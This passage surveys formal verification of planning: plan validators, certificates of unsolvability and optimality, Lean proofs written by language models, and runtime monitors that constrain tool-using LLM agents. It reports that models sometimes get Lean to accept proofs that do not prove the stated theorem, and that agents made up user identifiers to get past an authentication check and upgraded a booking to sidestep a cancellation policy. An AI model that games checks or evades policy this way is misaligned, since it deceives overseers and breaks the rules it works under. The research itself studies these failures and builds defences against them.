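For simplicity, the taxis share one fuel supply and each action uses one unit. With three units, the plan finishes. With two, the program carries out the first two actions, then returns an error that names the third action and describes the current world. No taxi has set off without fuel, but passenger 1 is still waiting at location 1. The operator could avoid this by simulating the whole plan first, but only if the simulation predicts fuel use correctly. The number in the type is only a counter, and the authors suggest that a realistic system would measure the fuel level during execution instead.

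The fuel type specifies how the counter changes but places no condition on the new world, so a handler that deleted every fact would have the same type. Users still need a separate proof that the handler updates the facts correctly.

The paper's second example checks that a taxi company gives drivers of each gender a fair share of the passenger trips. Suppose that four of ten drivers are women and the permitted margin is one fifth. Women must get at least 32% of the trips, which is 40% minus a fifth of 40%. The check ignores trips without passengers, and it starts only after 100 passenger trips, ten per driver, because the shares vary too much over fewer trips. If the next trip would break the rule, the program stops and returns an error containing a proof that the trip is unfair. PDDL has no practical way to express this rule because the rule requires counting drivers and trips across the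 whole plan.

*Actions You Can Handle* doesn't provide a way to repair a plan that fails such a check. As future work, it suggests using the error to change the planning problem, for instance by removing some of the male drivers, and then planning again. It also suggests that simulation will probably be a more promising use than running code from Agda on the machine itself, partly because industries such as car making restrict which programming languages their engineers may use.

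To check the plan itself, the 2021 paper returns to two rules, Halt and Seq, and starts from a complete world instead of a state. This is simpler than the PCP logic, but a derivation now covers only one initial world, and the rules no longer protect against contradictory effects. Suppose a taxi drives from location 1 to location 1. The paper's update function processes effects from last to first, so it adds the fact that the taxi is at location 1 and then removes it. The rules accept this action, which leaves the taxi with no location. Abdulaziz and Lammich's Isabelle definition deletes first, so it would leave the taxi at location 1.

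The doctoral thesis *Planning problems as types, plans as programs* (Hill, 2023) brings this line of work together. It presents several automated systems of rules in Agda for checking plans and shows how to add further constraints to them. In these systems, plans are both proof terms and executable functions.

### Durations, chance and sensing

The Agda systems check fixed sequences of instantaneous actions, each with one certain outcome. These plans have no branches, so they can't express Green's plan to "do j if you are at b, and otherwise do k". They also have no loops, unlike the generalized plans that Stein and colleagues write and check in Lean. Hill and colleagues left durations and simultaneous actions for future work. Other researchers have since dealt with durations and chance in Isabelle, but without treating the plan as a proof term.

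*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) defines validity for plans whose steps each have a starting time and a duration. It splits an action into an instantaneous start, an instantaneous end, and a condition that has to hold in between. When a passenger enters a lift between times 1.25 and 1.75, for example, the door has to stay open throughout. Any two of these starts and ends may coincide only if neither changes a fact that the other requires or adds a fact that the other removes. Abdulaziz and Koller prove that their validator follows this definition. That one proof covers every plan the validator checks, whereas the Agda systems need a new derivation for each plan.

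Proving that no plan exists is harder, because there is no plan to check. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) does this for problems with durations and whole-number quantities. In one example, someone has to mend fuses in a dark cellar by matchlight, with one hand free and a limited number of spare fuses. A verified program translates the problem into a network of timed automata, which are machines with clocks. An unverified program then searches the network and produces a certificate that the goal can't be reached, and a verified checker checks the certificate. The method doesn't cover quantities that change continuously, such as the charge in a robot's battery as it moves.

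*Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (Schäffeler, 2024) verifies an algorithm for Markov decision processes, in which an action can lead to several states with known probabilities. Such a process can model the gripper that drops one block in fifty, provided that rate is correct. The algorithm produces a policy instead of a fixed sequence of actions, so the robot can try again after it drops a block.

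*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) starts from the standard definition of planning with sensing. In this definition, a sensing action has preconditions like any other action, but it reveals whether certain facts are true instead of changing them. The initial state becomes a formula that describes all the possible initial states. To type such plans, the PCP logic would need a rule for branches, like linear logic's rule for ⊕. Even with that rule, the standard definition fits lunar work badly because, according to the paper, a rover's records become less accurate over time, its grasps sometimes fail, observations take time, and the rover can't repair some kinds of damage.

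*LEAP* (2026), short for "Lean as Policy", keeps sensing outside the proof. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, observes the scene and writes down its beliefs about it, along with a family of possible actions. Lean checks the resulting plan, and the robot carries out only plans that pass. Depending on the settings, passing can require a theorem that Lean's kernel accepts or only an exact integer calculation, and the system can also admit plans based on an estimate. The model may observe the scene once, or repeatedly so that it can notice when a block has slipped and make a new plan. Lean takes the model's beliefs as given, so if the model misjudges where a block is, Lean checks the plan against the wrong position.

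## When is a proof needed rather than a simulation of the plan?

A fixed plan in a deterministic model has only one possible execution, so a program can check it by replaying it step by step. VAL, a validator that Howey, Long and Fox described in 2004, does this and checks most competition plans in less than a tenth of a second. Agda took far longer to check Hill and colleagues' proofs. If the problem specifies the initial state completely, such a proof establishes nothing that a correct replay wouldn't.

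Replaying a plan is a reliable check only if the program that replays it is correct, and that program can have bugs. Replaying also doesn't help with claims about plans that nobody has produced, such as the claim that a problem has no solution, or that a program will solve every problem of a certain kind.

### Bugs in the validators

VAL is a plan validator written in C++. Its many speed optimisations make it hard to see whether the code matches PDDL's definition of a valid plan. Patrik Haslum wrote another validator, INVAL, to follow the definition more closely, but it is much slower. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) reports errors in both.

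VAL could accept a plan that doesn't work because it sometimes treated different facts as the same. If an action required (P OA OB) and the state contained (P O AOB) instead, VAL treated the precondition as satisfied, probably because the two facts look the same without the spaces. VAL also rejected some valid plans that contained an action without preconditions, and it crashed on 111 competition problems. INVAL could run forever if a domain's type definitions were circular. Apart from the crashes, these bugs had gone unnoticed through years of use because they hadn't shown up on the competition problems.

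Abdulaziz and Lammich separate the definition of a valid plan from the program that checks it. Their definition in Isabelle can use ordinary mathematics, such as sets, even where a computer couldn't run it efficiently. The definition takes 50 lines. The corresponding code takes 224 lines in VAL and 163 in INVAL, though the three support somewhat different features. A person still has to read those 50 lines and agree with them. To make mistakes less likely, Abdulaziz and Lammich also proved facts that should follow from a sensible definition, such as that a well-typed plan never leads to a state containing an undeclared predicate.

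They then wrote a faster program, which uses search trees instead of sets, and proved that it accepts exactly the plans that satisfy the definition. Isabelle translates this program into Standard ML, an ordinary programming language. On the competition's Visitall problems, the verified validator's slowest check took 1.3 seconds, compared with 0.5 for VAL and 51 for INVAL. On most other domains it was about as fast as VAL. This is unusual for verified software; the researchers mention a verified model checker about 400 times slower than its unverified counterpart.

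The proof does not cover the code that reads the PDDL files or displays the result. The validator also handles only part of PDDL, leaving out durations, for example, which Abdulaziz and Koller added later. They point out that a validator for plans with durations has to be a complicated program, so it is no longer the simple checker that people can trust.

For a single plan, then, it makes more sense to prove the validator correct once than to write a new proof for every plan.

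### Checking both of a planner's answers

If a planner reports that no plan with at most ten actions exists, a validator has no plan to replay. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (Abdulaziz and Kurz, 2023) presents a planner whose answer comes with a guarantee in this case too. Like SATPLAN, it translates the question "is there a plan with at most h steps?" into a formula of propositional logic. The formula has a variable for each fact at each time and one for each action at each step.

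For the two blocks and h = 1, it includes these conditions:

put(a, b)₀ → holding(a)₀
¬on(a, b)₀ ∧ on(a, b)₁ → put(a, b)₀

The upper line is a precondition. The lower line is a frame axiom, by which on(a, b) can become true only through an action that adds it. Initially, holding(a) and on(a, b) are both false, and the goal requires on(a, b) to be true at time 1. By the frame axiom, the robot must put a on b at step 0, but the precondition requires it to be holding a already, which it isn't. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable (no values of its variables make it true), so the problem has no one-step plan. With h = 2 the formula is satisfiable, and its action variables give the plan "pick up a, put a on b".

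Abdulaziz and Kurz proved in Isabelle that the formula is satisfiable if a plan with at most h actions exists, and that every set of values that satisfies it gives a valid plan. They leave the search to an ordinary, unverified SAT solver. If the solver finds satisfying values, a verified program checks them and turns them into a plan. If it finds that none exist, it has to supply a certificate of that result, which another verified program checks.

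Abdulaziz and Kurz used their planner to test Madagascar, a well-established planner that also relies on SAT solvers. For at least 24 problems, Madagascar produced an unsatisfiable formula although a short enough plan existed. Its incorrect constraints on which actions could occur together ruled out valid plans. A certificate from the SAT solver would not have revealed the error, because the formula really was unsatisfiable. The mistake was in the translation from the planning problem to the formula, a step that Abdulaziz and Kurz verified in their own planner.

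The verified program has about 1,200 lines, and its proof has about 17,500. The program often runs out of memory because it builds the whole formula before writing any of it out. Within 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory, the solver found solutions to 358 of the program's formulas for the Logistics domain and 986 of Madagascar's. The formulas that the verified program did complete were usually faster to solve.

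The guarantee applies to a problem file in which another program has already replaced the variables in PDDL's actions with particular objects, so an error in that step would go unnoticed. The guarantee also covers only plans of up to h steps. It can show that a problem has no plan at all only if h is at least the length of the longest plan the problem could need. Abdulaziz and other colleagues have verified algorithms for calculating such limits, but the limits can be enormous because some problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi, need very long plans.

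### Proving that no plan exists

The organisers of a 2016 competition for detecting unsolvable problems had no general way to check the planners' answers. To discourage guessing, they disqualified a planner from a whole domain if it wrongly reported one of its problems as unsolvable. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, introduced certificates that an independent program can check. Each certificate describes a set of states that

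- contains the initial state,
- contains no goal state, and
- is inductive, which means that no action leads out of it.

A plan would have to start inside the set and end outside it, so no plan exists.

Suppose a Spanner problem has two loose nuts and only one usable spanner. Let S be the set of all states with fewer usable spanners than loose nuts. The initial state is in S, because 1 < 2. A goal state has no loose nuts, and there can't be fewer than zero usable spanners, so S contains no goal state. Walking and picking up a spanner change neither number. Tightening a nut uses up a spanner, so both numbers go down by one and there are still fewer usable spanners than loose nuts. S is therefore inductive, and the problem is unsolvable.

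The same set works for 1,000 nuts and 999 spanners. The worker can pick up any combination of spanners on the way to the gate, so this problem has at least 2⁹⁹⁹ reachable states, too many for any computer to examine one by one.

Every unsolvable problem has a certificate of this kind, because the states reachable from the initial state always form a suitable set. But that set may not have a short description. Abdulaziz and Kurz note that if every unsolvable problem had a short certificate that was quick to check, the complexity classes NP and PSPACE would be equal, which most theorists doubt.

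A planner also has to find the set. In Eriksson and colleagues' method, it builds the certificate from its own search. During the search, the planner discards some states using a heuristic, a rule for estimating the distance to the goal. The certificate includes every state the planner examined, along with sets showing that the goal can't be reached from the discarded states. A planner that doesn't detect the shortage of spanners could therefore produce a huge certificate for a problem that has a very short one. To keep the checks fast, the planner writes the sets as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes-or-no tests.

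Eriksson and colleagues added certificates to an existing planner and tested it with two heuristics on 702 unsolvable problems. They gave the planner 30 minutes for each problem and the checker four hours.

| | h^max heuristic | Merge-and-shrink heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without a certificate | 212 | 223 |
| Solved with a certificate | 136 | 191 |
| Certificate checked | 123 | 155 |

The remaining certificates failed because the checker ran out of time or memory, not because they were wrong. Requiring a checked certificate still reduced the number of usable answers by 42% with h^max and 30% with merge-and-shrink.

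The checker in this experiment was an unverified C++ program, so it could have had bugs like VAL's. The Lean project *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning* has since produced a verified checker for a later version of the certificates.

### Proving that no plan is cheaper

A validator can add up a plan's cost, but it can't determine whether a lower-cost plan exists. Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023), in *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*, first tried to reuse the certificates for unsolvable problems. They add a cost counter to the problem and allow only plans that cost less than c, the cost of the best known plan. If c is the lowest possible cost, the new problem is unsolvable, and a certificate can show this.

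The new problem can be far harder than the original. Suppose a robot has to turn on 20 lights, each with its own switch. With a good heuristic, a planner finds the best plan after examining 20 states. In the version that lets the robot flip only 19 switches, the planner can reach every combination with at least one light off, and it has to examine 1,048,555 states to show that none of them leads to the goal. Nothing checks the program that adds the counter, either.

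Mugdan and colleagues therefore developed rules for proving lower bounds on cost directly. The main rule derives a bound for one state from bounds already known for the states that can follow it. Suppose a state is not a goal state and only two actions are possible in it. One costs 6 and leads to a state from which reaching the goal costs at least 2 more. The other costs 4 and leads to a state from which reaching the goal costs at least 5 more. Any plan from the original state then costs at least 8, the smaller of 6 + 2 and 4 + 5.

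The rule also works for sets of states, which keeps proofs short. For the two blocks, suppose that each action costs 1. Let N be the set of states in which a is not on b. None of these is a goal state, so every plan from N costs at least 1. Let M be the set of states in N in which the hand is not holding a. The robot can put a on b only if it is holding a, so every action from M leads to a state in N. A plan from M therefore costs at least 1 + 1 = 2. The initial state s₀ is in M, so no plan costs less than "pick up a, put a on b".

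All the certificates in Mugdan and colleagues' experiments passed the check, though certification added some running time. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) object in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* that the method suits only certain planners. Many planners use pattern databases, which store the distance to the goal in simplified versions of the problem. It is unclear how to certify these distances with Mugdan and colleagues' rules without repeating much of the calculation for every state.

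Dold and colleagues go back to inductive sets, but pair each state with the cost of reaching it. To show that every plan costs at least B, a certificate describes a set of these pairs. The set must include the initial state with cost 0 and no goal state with a cost below B, and no action may lead out of it. For the two blocks and B = 2, one such set contains every state in M with any cost, every state in N with a cost of at least 1, and every state with a cost of at least 2. An action from M leads to N and adds 1 to the cost, and an action from a state with a cost of at least 1 brings the cost to at least 2, so no action leads out of the set. Every goal state in the set has a cost of at least 2.

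They write the set and the proofs as pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities whose variables are 0 or 1. For instance, x + y + z ≥ 3 means that three facts are all true. The proof checker, VeriPB, allows only a few kinds of steps, such as adding inequalities together, or dividing one by a whole number and rounding up. Suppose that at least one of each pair among x, y and z is true:

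x + y ≥ 1, y + z ≥ 1, x + z ≥ 1.

Adding these gives 2x + 2y + 2z ≥ 3. Dividing by 2 and rounding up gives x + y + z ≥ 2, so at least two of the three variables are true. This arithmetic is convenient for reasoning about costs, which a certificate represents as binary numbers.

The planner writes most of the proof during its search, adding an entry for each state it examines. Dold and colleagues argue that this slows down A*, the usual search algorithm for finding optimal plans, by no more than a constant factor, as long as the heuristic's estimates can also be justified efficiently. The time to check a proof grows only polynomially with the size of the proof and the problem. But the proof grows with the search, so a planner that examines ten million states produces at least ten million entries.

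In 2026, *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, an entry in Isabelle's public archive of proofs, confirmed that a valid certificate rules out lower-cost plans. AI models wrote most of the entry. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash proved that result with human guidance. Claude Fable 5 then proved, with little guidance, that a completed A* search yields a valid certificate.

### One program for every problem in a domain

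A completeness proof shows in advance that a generalized plan works for every valid problem. Without one, a validator could still check each plan it produces before the robot carries it out, but if the check failed, the robot would have no plan. Earlier automatic methods could prove completeness only for simple cases, such as clearing a single block. Stein and colleagues obtained such proofs for 12 of 13 standard domains, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the language model.

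An ordinary Python program first translates the PDDL domain into Lean. It replaces objects with numbers and turns each predicate into a function that returns true or false. In Spanner, for example, at(x, y) returns true if object x is at location y. Each action gets a precondition, which is a proposition about the current state, and an effect, which is a function that returns the next state.

The language model writes a function called solve, which takes an initial state s and a goal g and returns a list of actions. If π stands for solve(s, g), the theorem to prove is that for every s and g,

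ValidInit(s) ∧ ValidGoal(s, g) → ValidPlan(π, s) ∧ SatisfiesGoal(runPlan(π, s), g).

The function runPlan applies the actions in order without checking their preconditions. ValidPlan also requires each action's preconditions to hold when that action is applied. Without this requirement, solve could return a plan in which the worker tightens nuts with spanners that are still lying along the path.

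ValidInit and ValidGoal specify which problems the program has to solve. In Spanner, they require that there are enough spanners, that all nuts start loose, and that the goal is to tighten all of them. They also require that no location can be reached from itself by following the links.

The program that the model wrote for Spanner works roughly like this:

```
solve(s, g):
    follow the links from the worker's location,
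        picking up every usable spanner on the way
    for each loose nut:
        if the worker has a usable spanner, tighten the nut with it
        otherwise, skip the nut
```

Suppose the path runs from a shed, through two locations with a spanner at each, to a gate with two loose nuts. The program returns seven actions: three walks, two pick-ups and two tightenings. With 100 spanners along the path, the worker would pick up all 100, though only two nuts need tightening. The theorem allows this because it doesn't limit the plan's length.

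Lean requires recursive functions to terminate, so the part of the program that follows the links uses a counter that starts at the number of objects in the problem and goes down by one with each walk. The proof has to show that the worker reaches the gate before the counter runs out, which is true because the path never revisits a location.

The proof must also show that the program never skips a nut in a valid problem. One way is to show that the worker starts tightening with at least as many usable spanners as there are loose nuts, and that each tightening reduces both numbers by one. This is the same argument used for the unsolvable Spanner problem, but with the inequality reversed.

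### How the model found the proofs

The model had to write the programs before it could prove anything about them. Lean checked that each program was well-formed, and VAL checked the plans that each program produced for six small problems. Ten programs passed on the first attempt and the other three after one correction.

For the proofs, the model also received some lemmas that another program had generated from the PDDL. Many state what an action leaves unchanged, for example that walking never changes what the worker is carrying. They serve the same purpose as frame axioms, but nobody has to write them by hand.

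In the basic method, the model writes the whole proof at once. If Lean reports an error, the model sees the error message and writes the whole proof again, up to six times. This worked for seven domains: Delivery, Ferry, Grippers, Heavy, Hiking, Logistics and Satellite. None needed more than four versions. For the other six domains, the model's first reply was that a complete proof was too complex to write in one go.

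For those six, Stein and colleagues used an iterative method. The model first writes a sketch that states all the lemmas it expects to need, and it can leave some of them unproved at first. Lean checks the definitions and lemmas one at a time. When one fails, the model repairs it and can add further lemmas, while keeping the parts Lean has already accepted. The process stops if the same lemma fails six times in a row. This method produced complete proofs for Blocksworld, Goldminer, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner.

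The total times ranged from about 9 to 54 minutes. In the table, "parts" are the definitions, lemmas and theorems that the model wrote, and "exchanges" are the requests it answered while working on the proof.

| Domain | Method | Parts of the program | Parts of the proof | Exchanges | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Basic | 5 | 9 | 3 | 9 min |
| Logistics | Basic | 16 | 46 | 3 | 20 min |
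| Blocksworld | Iterative | 10 | 42 | 24 | 30 min |
| Spanner | Iterative | 9 | 46 | 36 | 49 min |
| Rovers | Iterative | 17 | 66 | 45 | 54 min |

The proofs took most of this time. For Spanner, the program took less than four minutes and the proof more than 45.

Transport was the only domain without a proof. Its program solved every problem in the easy and medium test sets of the 2023 International Planning Competition, so it may well be complete.

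Language models sometimes get Lean to accept code without proving what the user wanted, so each proof also had to pass four checks:

- The code must not contain custom notation or macros, which could change the meaning of whatever comes after them.
- The final file must contain the theorem exactly as the researchers stated it, since a model could make it easier by adding an assumption.
- The proof must not depend on any axioms besides Lean's standard ones.
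- Lean must rebuild the whole file from scratch, and a separate checker must accept it. This guards against tricks that bypass the kernel, and against errors from checking the file piece by piece.

### What people supplied

The researchers wrote the validity constraints for each domain, using existing problem generators and example problems as a guide. If a constraint is too strict, the theorem doesn't cover some problems that the program should solve. If two constraints contradict each other, no problem is valid, and Lean would accept a completeness proof even for a program that always returned an empty plan. Checking that some real problems satisfy all the constraints guards against this.

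They also supplied invariants, which are properties that hold in the initial state and that every action preserves. In Spanner, for example, every nut is either tightened or loose. The model could in principle have derived the invariants from the initial constraints and the actions, but supplying them made its task easier. The model still had to prove that each action preserves them, so an invariant that some action breaks would have been caught, but one that wrongly excluded some initial states might have gone unnoticed.

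The model started from strategy descriptions in the researchers' earlier work, which the researchers checked and revised where necessary. For every domain except Rovers, they had already proved by hand that their earlier Python program was complete. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can turn a good strategy into a verified program, but it is weaker evidence that a model can find a strategy and prove it correct without help. Rovers is the most informative success because nobody had a completeness proof for it before.

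The theorem applies to the Lean version of each domain. Stein and colleagues argue on paper that their translation preserves the meaning of the PDDL, but they have not verified the Python program that performs it, so readers must trust it as they must trust Hill and colleagues' translator. VAL checked the plans against the original PDDL, which offers some protection, but these tests covered only six small problems per domain. The Python program also handles only part of PDDL and does not support action costs.

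The 13 domains came from a set of 17 in the earlier work. The researchers left out Gripper because it resembles Grippers, and Beluga because language models struggle to find a generalized plan for it. They left out Minigrid and Visitall because it is hard to specify which of their problems are solvable.

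## Can the plans of language-model agents be verified before they act?

Software can check a language model's plan before the agent acts and prove that every run that follows the plan will obey a set of formal rules. The proof no longer applies if the agent departs from the plan, which a language-model agent can do at any step. Developers therefore combine such proofs with a runtime monitor, or use a monitor alone.

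Language-model agents act through tools, which are functions the model can call, such as "look up a reservation" or "cancel a reservation". A tool usually comes with a prose description instead of a list of the facts it adds and removes. The software behind the tool may not enforce the company's policy, so an agent can cancel a reservation in violation of that policy. Plans also depend on results available only during execution, such as the date of a booking. A plan that branches on such a result has many possible runs, so replaying one run is not enough to check the plan.

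### Plans without branches

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) applies model checking to everyday plans written by a language model. A model checker is a program that searches every state a system can reach for violations of a rule. VeriPlan translates the user's rules into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "A happens before B" and "C never happens". It then translates the rules back into English so that the user can confirm them and decide how strictly to apply each one.

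In one example, a family counsellor has to escort three relatives to another room, one at a time. Suppose they are Ann, Ben and Cal, and Ben can't be left alone with either of the others. A plan that takes Ann first fails the check because it leaves Ben with Cal. The counsellor has to take Ben first, bring Ben back after moving one of the others, and take Ben again at the end. In a study, 12 participants rated both the plans and the system higher with model checking.

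VeriPlan handles only fixed lists of steps and doesn't monitor their execution. More recent systems represent a plan as a network of states and transitions. One, CaMeLoT, checks an agent's whole plan against temporal rules before execution, according to *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). In *SOTERIA* (2026), He, Desai and colleagues combine another, Soteria, with a runtime monitor.

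### Contracts and policy rules

Soteria needs two kinds of specification. One is a contract for each tool, with a precondition on the tool's inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. The contract for a payment tool, for example, might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that the tool returns a confirmation number.

Policy rules restrict the order of calls and the data that passes between them. In the airline domain, an agent must check that none of a reservation's flights has already been flown before it cancels the reservation. As a formula, this is

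∀c ∈ Cancel. ∃f ∈ NoneFlown. step(f) < step(c) ∧ res(f) = res(c) ∧ result(f) = true.

One rule requires that, before any cancellation, a check on the same reservation has returned "true". Another requires a refund's amount to come from an earlier lookup of the reservation. Soteria enforces this second rule by tracking which tool results contributed to each variable. The tracking shows only that the amount depends on the lookup, so a refund of twice the ticket price would satisfy the rule.

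A language model drafted the contracts and rules from the policy document and the tool descriptions. The researchers then went through each policy clause by clause, correcting the drafts and adding what was missing. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules.

### A cancellation plan that fails

Soteria's planner, also a language model, writes each plan as a guarded transition system. This is a graph whose nodes are stages of the procedure and whose edges are tool calls. An edge can have a guard, a condition that must be true before the agent may follow it. Suppose that a customer asks to cancel a reservation, and that the policy allows this only within 24 hours of booking. The planner might write:

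```
resv  = look up the reservation
hours = time between booking and now
if hours ≤ 24:  cancel the reservation, then stop (done)
otherwise:      stop (not permitted)
```

Soteria makes three checks on this plan and sends the resulting formulas to Dafny. For each stage, it builds a formula Σ that covers every combination of values the plan's variables could have there. At the cancellation, Σ includes the postconditions of the two earlier tools and the condition hours ≤ 24.

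The contract check requires Σ, together with any guard on the call, to imply the tool's precondition. For example, if a payment tool requires a positive amount, a plan that charges a customer the price minus a voucher fails the check if the voucher could be worth more than the price.

The progress check looks for stages that no run can reach and for stages where a run could get stuck. The plan above passes, because hours is either at most 24 or more than 24. If the second branch covered only bookings more than 48 hours old, a booking made 30 hours ago would leave the agent without a next step.

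This plan fails only the policy check. Soteria adds a numbered log of the relevant calls, used only in the proof, and requires every rule to hold wherever the plan can stop. On the path that includes the cancellation, the log contains one call to Cancel and none to NoneFlown. The formula is false because it requires a call to NoneFlown before every call to Cancel. Dafny reports an error, and Soteria sends the failed rule to the planner.

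The repaired plan has to call NoneFlown, branch on the result, and cancel only if it is "true". The proof then covers every booking time and every result of the check. The rule holds on the path to "not permitted" because nothing is cancelled, so a plan that refused every request would also pass.

The planner can retry up to eight times. If no version passes every check, Soteria uses the one that came closest to passing and warns the agent about the rules it could not verify. Ready-made sub-plans for common procedures, such as cancellations and refunds, make success more likely. Soteria verifies each sub-plan once and afterwards relies only on its contract. In the airline domain, GPT-5.4-mini produced a fully verified plan 65 out of 68 times with sub-plans, compared with 38 out of 60 without them.

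These proofs assume that the contracts describe the tools correctly. If NoneFlown returned "true" for a passenger who had already taken the first flight, the plan would still pass. Soteria also rejects plans that loop back to an earlier stage, whereas the generalized plans that Stein and colleagues prove in Lean can loop.

### When the agent leaves the plan

Another language model carries out the plan, and by default it can call any tool at any time. Soteria shows it the remaining steps as a flowchart and removes branches as results arrive. Before each call, a runtime monitor adds the proposed call to the record of earlier ones and tests whether it would break any rule.

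If the agent tries to cancel without calling NoneFlown, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing check. Once the check has returned "true", the monitor allows the cancellation. The monitor also compares each result with the tool's postcondition and stops the whole run if the result doesn't satisfy it, because the contract must then be wrong. The monitor evaluates the rules directly on the recorded calls, without a theorem prover, so it adds very little time.

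Some rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. When the agent writes the file, a monitor can't yet determine whether the agent will read it back. Soteria therefore proves that every path to the plan's successful end includes the required action, and the monitor checks again when the task finishes.

In a strict mode, the agent can make only the calls that a fully verified plan allows next. This also blocks harmless calls. For example, if the customer asks about a second reservation, the agent can't look it up in the middle of the cancellation.

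### How much the verified plan contributes

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks from an airline benchmark, a retail benchmark and Toolathlon, a collection of longer tasks that involve files, documents and command lines. They compared Soteria with an agent that only read the policy and with three systems that check actions during execution. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. Each cell below gives Soteria's success rate, then the best alternative's.

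| Model | Airline, 50 tasks (%) | Retail, 114 tasks (%) | Toolathlon, 43 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0 / 50.0 | 35.1 / 20.2 | 11.6 / 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0 / 36.0 | 45.6 / 38.6 | 16.3 / 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 / 30.0 | 56.1 / 31.6 | 9.3 / 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 / 56.0 | 90.4 / 46.5 | 18.6 / 11.6 |

Conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, was 100% for Soteria with every model on every benchmark, while no alternative exceeded 93%. But the researchers measured conformance against the same rules that Soteria's monitor enforces, so a monitor that blocks every violation will score 100% even if the rules capture the policy badly. The researchers also corrected encoding errors in some rules and added missing rules while auditing the results.

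An unguarded run in the airline domain shows how the formal rules can differ from the policy. The agent upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, a workaround the policy forbids. The formal eligibility rule accepts a cancellation if an earlier lookup shows business class. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and then checked whether the flight had been flown would satisfy this rule, although one of the other 22 airline rules might still block the cancellation.

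Without a guardrail, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the tasks on Toolathlon, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%, all without violations. Many of the violations were failures to read a file before or after writing it, so someone who cared only about the finished work might prefer the unguarded agent.

To find out which parts of Soteria mattered, He and colleagues started with an unverified plan and added one component at a time, using the airline tasks:

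| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance / success (%) | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance / success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74 / 44 | 54 / 32 |
| With verification | 80 / 46 | 56 / 32 |
| With sub-plans | 80 / 50 | 58 / 38 |
| With the monitor | 100 / 60 | 100 / 62 |

Verification alone made little difference. After the researchers added sub-plans, nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed the checks, but the agent still broke a rule in a fifth of the tasks, probably because it didn't follow the plans. Most of the improvement in conformance came from the monitor.

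The experiment did not test Soteria's monitor without a verified plan. The closest comparison is AgentSpec, an existing monitor for which the researchers translated their rules. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. For that model, the verified plan may have added little to task success.

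The plans seem to have helped more in the retail domain. Without them, Claude Opus 4.6 often looked up everything it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. It made a change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. With a plan that specified which change to make and when, it made the change every time. The researchers ran the component-by-component test only on the airline tasks, so an unverified plan might have had the same effect in retail.

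### Monitors without a plan

Blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent completes its task. Dantas and colleagues cite an experiment in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents got around an authentication check by making up user identifiers. The survey calls the trade-off between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks the "verifier tax" and rates the evidence for it as very uncertain because it comes from a single study.

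A system can reduce this drawback by steering the agent towards an allowed action. Agent-C, which the survey also describes, applies the rules while the model is generating a tool call, so the model never produces a forbidden call. With GPT-5, this raised conformance from 83.7% to 100% and the share of completed tasks from 66.1% to 70.6%.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a monitor with policies written in Lean. The paper proves that the program that allows or denies each call agrees exactly with the policy's meaning in temporal logic, much as Abdulaziz and Lammich proved their validator correct. After a denial, the monitor can give the agent an explanation and a hint, or Lean can search for a similar call and prove that the policy allows it, without using the language model. In tests with five Qwen models, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the monitor and none with it. When the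 monitor gave explanations, it did not significantly change how many tasks the agents completed.

A monitor also needs an accurate record of what has happened. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a system can enforce rules about earlier calls only if it has reliable information about where each piece of data came from. Some relevant facts, such as whether a customer agreed to a fee, exist only in ordinary language. *MENTOR* (2026) uses a second language model to label such text before applying its formal rules, and *Sapien* (2026) lets a policy call a language model to judge conditions written in prose. If a label is wrong, such a monitor can reach the wrong decision even when its formal part is correct.

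*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) has the same weakness. It uses a language model to turn a safety request into a Python function that allows or denies actions, and to write formal conditions the function must satisfy. Nagini, a verifier for Python, then proves that the function satisfies them. Dantas and colleagues therefore class VeriGuard as theorem proving, in contrast to VeriPlan's model checking. The proof is about the function that judges actions, so the agent doesn't need a plan.

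At run time, another call to a language model extracts the function's inputs from the agent's text, and this step can introduce errors. VeriGuard's own instructions include an example with a function that blocks emails to addresses outside a company. The sample request is to email "alex@example.com and Dona Jhonson", and the sample answer lists "dona@example.com" as the second recipient. The request doesn't contain that address, so a verified function would be checking an invented one.

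VeriGuard reduced the success rate of attacks to zero on a security benchmark with all four models tested. But a language model that judged each action directly, without any proof, also reduced it to zero. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one by one, the rate reached zero before they added formal verification. VeriGuard usually interfered less with legitimate work than the direct judge did. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 63.3% of their tasks under VeriGuard and 40.2% under the direct judge.

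### Certificates for actions that have happened

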